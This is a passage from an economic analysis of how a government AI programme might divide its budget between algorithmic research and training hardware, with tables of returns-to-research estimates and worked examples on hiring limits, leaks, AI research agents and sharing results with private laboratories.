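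The second measure is closer to what a ministry would pay for, because it combines OpenAI's staff with its spending on compute. Ho and Whitfill put annual growth on a logarithmic scale at 1.3 for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, so research input grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

| Source | Field | Measure of research | r | Interval |
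|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | People publishing | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | People publishing | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None |
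| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly the cost of running models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The last estimate of r divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86, which leaves experiment compute out of the research input. Using the combined growth rate of 1.15 instead would lower r to 0.8.

All the estimates for language models depend heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. Epoch AI says much of the literature uses a gain of about 3 times a year, while its own best guess is 10 times. It expects using the higher figure to raise r "several-fold", but r is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, so it would only about double. With Ho and Whitfill's research growth of 1.15, a tenfold gain gives an r of 2.0. The ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval, 2 and 50 times a year, give 0.6 and 3.4.

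Counting academic research would probably raise r further. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so total research would have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, and each doubling would have produced more progress. Excluding scale-dependent gains would lower r. An r of about 1 is a reasonable central value for a budget, though 0.5 and 2 are also easy to defend.

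### Budgets of different sizes

The next table applies the formula to three budgets, each with an accessible stock of $50 billion. The smallest is about the size of the proposed CERN for AI, and the largest is one year of Apollo-scale spending. The figures in brackets compare effective compute at the best split with effective compute when the whole budget goes to hardware.

| Budget | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
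|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 0% | 0% | 19% (1.04×) |
| $100 billion | 0% | 25% (1.13×) | 50% (2×) |
| $244 billion | 20% (1.12×) | 40% (1.8×) | 60% (6.2×) |

Small programmes should mostly use what others have discovered. A $35 billion programme would have to spend its entire budget on research to add 70% to the accessible stock, leaving no chips for the final run. A large programme can add much more to the stock and still buy a large cluster.

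For the middle budget, choosing the best split matters little if r is 1. It raises effective compute by 13%, which equals about a month of growth if training compute continues to quadruple each year. If r is 2, the best split doubles effective compute, which equals six months of growth.

The size of S, the accessible stock, matters as much as r. With a $100 billion budget and an r of 1, the best research share is 40% if S is $20 billion and zero if S is $100 billion. The $50 billion figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to measure.

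The results for the largest budget probably overstate the share that should go to research. A 40% share of $244 billion is $97 billion, almost twice the stock that the whole field built up over many years, and the programme would have to spend it all before one training run. Ho and Whitfill warn that the standard research equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In the chess data, λ is about 0.39, so doubling the pace of research spending speeds up progress by only 31%. If AI research is similar, a programme in a hurry should put less into research than the table suggests.

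### Choosing a split without knowing r

A ministry has to set its budget before anyone knows r. The next table shows what a given research share would mean for the $100 billion programme if r turns out to be 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Research share | Effective compute if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 92 | 112.5 | 169 |
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 200 |

Putting a quarter of the budget into research loses 8% if r is low (0.5) but gains 69% if r is high. If the three values of r are equally likely, a 25% share has the highest average of the three choices, at 124, just above the even split's 123.6. The even split is much riskier because it loses 29% if r is low.

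Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a ministry may care more about the number of doublings than about the total. If so, it can use the average r in the formula. The average of 0.5, 1 and 2 is 1.17, which gives a research share of 31%. Uncertainty about r is therefore a reason to fund some research, even though the best share would be zero if r were known to be 0.5.

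### Adding a hiring limit

So far the model lets the programme buy as much research as it likes. Suppose instead that research needs 60% experiments and 40% staff. This is close to OpenAI's budget for 2024, which Ho and Whitfill put at $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, or 59% compute. (Their more detailed calculation gives about 75%.)

In the first example, with r = 1 and a budget of 100, the programme would ideally spend 25 on research: 15 on experiments and 10 on staff. But suppose it can hire only 5 units of staff. How much this matters depends on whether experiments can replace people.

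If they can't, 5 units of staff can use only 7.5 units of experiments. Research spending therefore stops at 12.5, and the other 87.5 goes to hardware for the final run. Effective compute is 87.5 × (1 + 12.5/50), or about 109.4.

If the inputs combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, with an elasticity of 1, research effort is:

(experiments/0.6)^0.6 × (staff/0.4)^0.4

Dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 sets the scale so that a balanced research budget of 25 counts as 25 units of effort. With staff fixed at 5, running more experiments raises the programme's research effort, but each one adds less than the last.

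| Spending on experiments | Research effort | Hardware for the final run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 109.4 |
| 12.6 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 110.5 |
| 20 | 22.5 | 75 | 108.8 |

The best choice is to spend about 12.6 on experiments. Total research spending is then 17.6, down from 25 without the limit, and experiments take 72% of it instead of 60%. In both versions, a hiring limit moves money from research to the final run, but less of it if experiments can partly replace staff.

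Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at either 2.58 or about zero, and the first version is close to the estimate of about zero. An elasticity of 2.58 would let the programme replace staff more easily than the Cobb-Douglas form does, and effective compute would be between 110.5 and the 112.5 it would reach with no limit.

These losses are small because 5 units of staff is a generous limit, equal to $5 billion of pay or about 5,100 senior researchers at $976,000 each. With the team of 500 from the hiring section, the best result is 101.2 if experiments can't replace people and 102.0 in the Cobb-Douglas form. The programme should then spend only about 1% to 4% of its budget on research. For a programme of this size, hiring freely would be worth about as much as another $11 billion of chips. The calculation treats every dollar of pay as equally productive, so 500 exceptional people could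 do better than this.

### Why companies spend more on research

AI companies put a far larger share of their spending into research than is optimal in the model. Excluding the cost of serving customers, about 83% of MiniMax's spending and 91% of Z.ai's goes to experiments and staff rather than final training runs. In the model, the research share can never exceed r/(1 + r), even with an unlimited budget. Matching these shares would require an r of about 5 for MiniMax and 10 for Z.ai, far above most published estimates.

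Smaller projects show the same pattern. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the compute used to develop Moshi, a speech model. Training the final models took less than 4% of the total, while designing the architecture and tuning its settings took 71%.

One explanation is that using existing research costs money. Developers have to test published methods on their own models, find good settings and repair failed runs, and all of this counts as research spending even when it produces no new method. Suppose the $100 billion programme has to spend $10 billion on such work before it can use any of the accessible stock. It should then put $20 billion of the remaining $90 billion into new research and $70 billion into the final run. Research takes 30% of the budget instead of 25%, and effective compute falls to 98.

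Companies also use the same research in several models, and not all of their experiment compute goes to finding new methods. A state that plans a series of models should likewise expect to use each discovery more than once. The calculated research share is therefore better read as the budget for finding new methods, and the ministry needs a further allowance for getting existing methods to work.

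### Scale, prices and leaks

Scale-dependent gains move the split towards hardware. If half of the improvement that r measures came from larger training runs, an r of 1 should be 0.5, and the best research share for the $100 billion programme falls from 25% to zero. *Efficiency vs Capability* also calculates that efficiency would have risen by 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale if only gains that are the same at every scale counted. Dividing this by the growth in laboratory staff implies an r of about 0.1, at which research would be worth funding only for budgets of nearly $500 billion or more. This is too pessimistic because it leaves out methods such as the transformer, which had to be invented before they could be scaled up. A programme that expects to find another such method should keep more money for research, especially for large experiments.

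Rising chip prices work slightly in favour of research. In the hardware section's example, a 1% larger hardware budget bought only 0.9% more chips. Including this raises the best research share from 25% to 29%. (Salaries would rise too if the state hired on a large scale, which would offset some of the shift.)

Leaks make research less valuable to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. If the rival immediately gets half of each efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, research with an r of 1 adds to the lead as if r were 0.5, and the best research share is again zero. Leaks from other developers also favour hardware, because they enlarge the stock that the programme can use for free. If companies become more secretive, the accessible stock falls behind the frontier and the state has to pay for more research itself.

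### AI researchers

When a hiring limit keeps research spending below its best level, AI systems that do research move the split back towards research. In the example with 5 units of staff, agents that fully replaced the missing people at the same cost would let the programme return to spending 25 on research. If the agents were cheaper than people, the programme would get more research for the same money.

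However, adding agents without more experiments would achieve much less. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, in the Cobb-Douglas case, returns fall to a third of their usual level if research labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed. This would reduce their estimate of 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate of 0.96 to 0.32. For the $100 billion programme, 0.32 is below the threshold of 0.5.

If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, there is also a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up algorithmic progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold with no extra compute. The ceiling depends very strongly on the elasticity. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers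 it to twofold, and an elasticity of zero allows no speed-up.

According to METR (2026), the most uncertain part of this feedback is how better models affect the pace of algorithmic progress. METR describes its parameter estimates as "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Sharing results with private laboratories

Sharing discoveries with private laboratories moves the split strongly towards research if the government counts the benefit to those companies. A new method then improves the companies' chips as well as the state's. If P is the value of the private chips that can use it, the government wants to maximise:

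(h + P) × (1 + s/S)^r

The best research spending becomes (r(B + P) − S)/(1 + r), capped at the whole budget. Suppose private laboratories have chips worth another $100 billion. With r = 1 and the same budget and stock as before, the state should spend $75 billion on research, three times as much as when it counted only its own model. Total effective compute is then 312.5, compared with 200 if the state buys only hardware.

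Real private fleets are larger. At the programme's cost per chip, half of the compute at the five leading American developers was worth about $170 billion at the end of 2025. With a fleet of that value, the best split under the formula is to spend the entire budget on research. But companies keep some of their discoveries secret, so some of the state's research would only repeat what they already know, and they would benefit less than the formula implies.

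A hiring limit also reduces effective compute more when the state shares its results. With 5 units of staff and no way to replace people with experiments, the state can still spend only $12.5 billion on research. In the example with $100 billion of private chips, total effective compute falls from 312.5 to 234.4, or 25%. The same limit reduced effective compute by less than 3% when the state counted only its own model.
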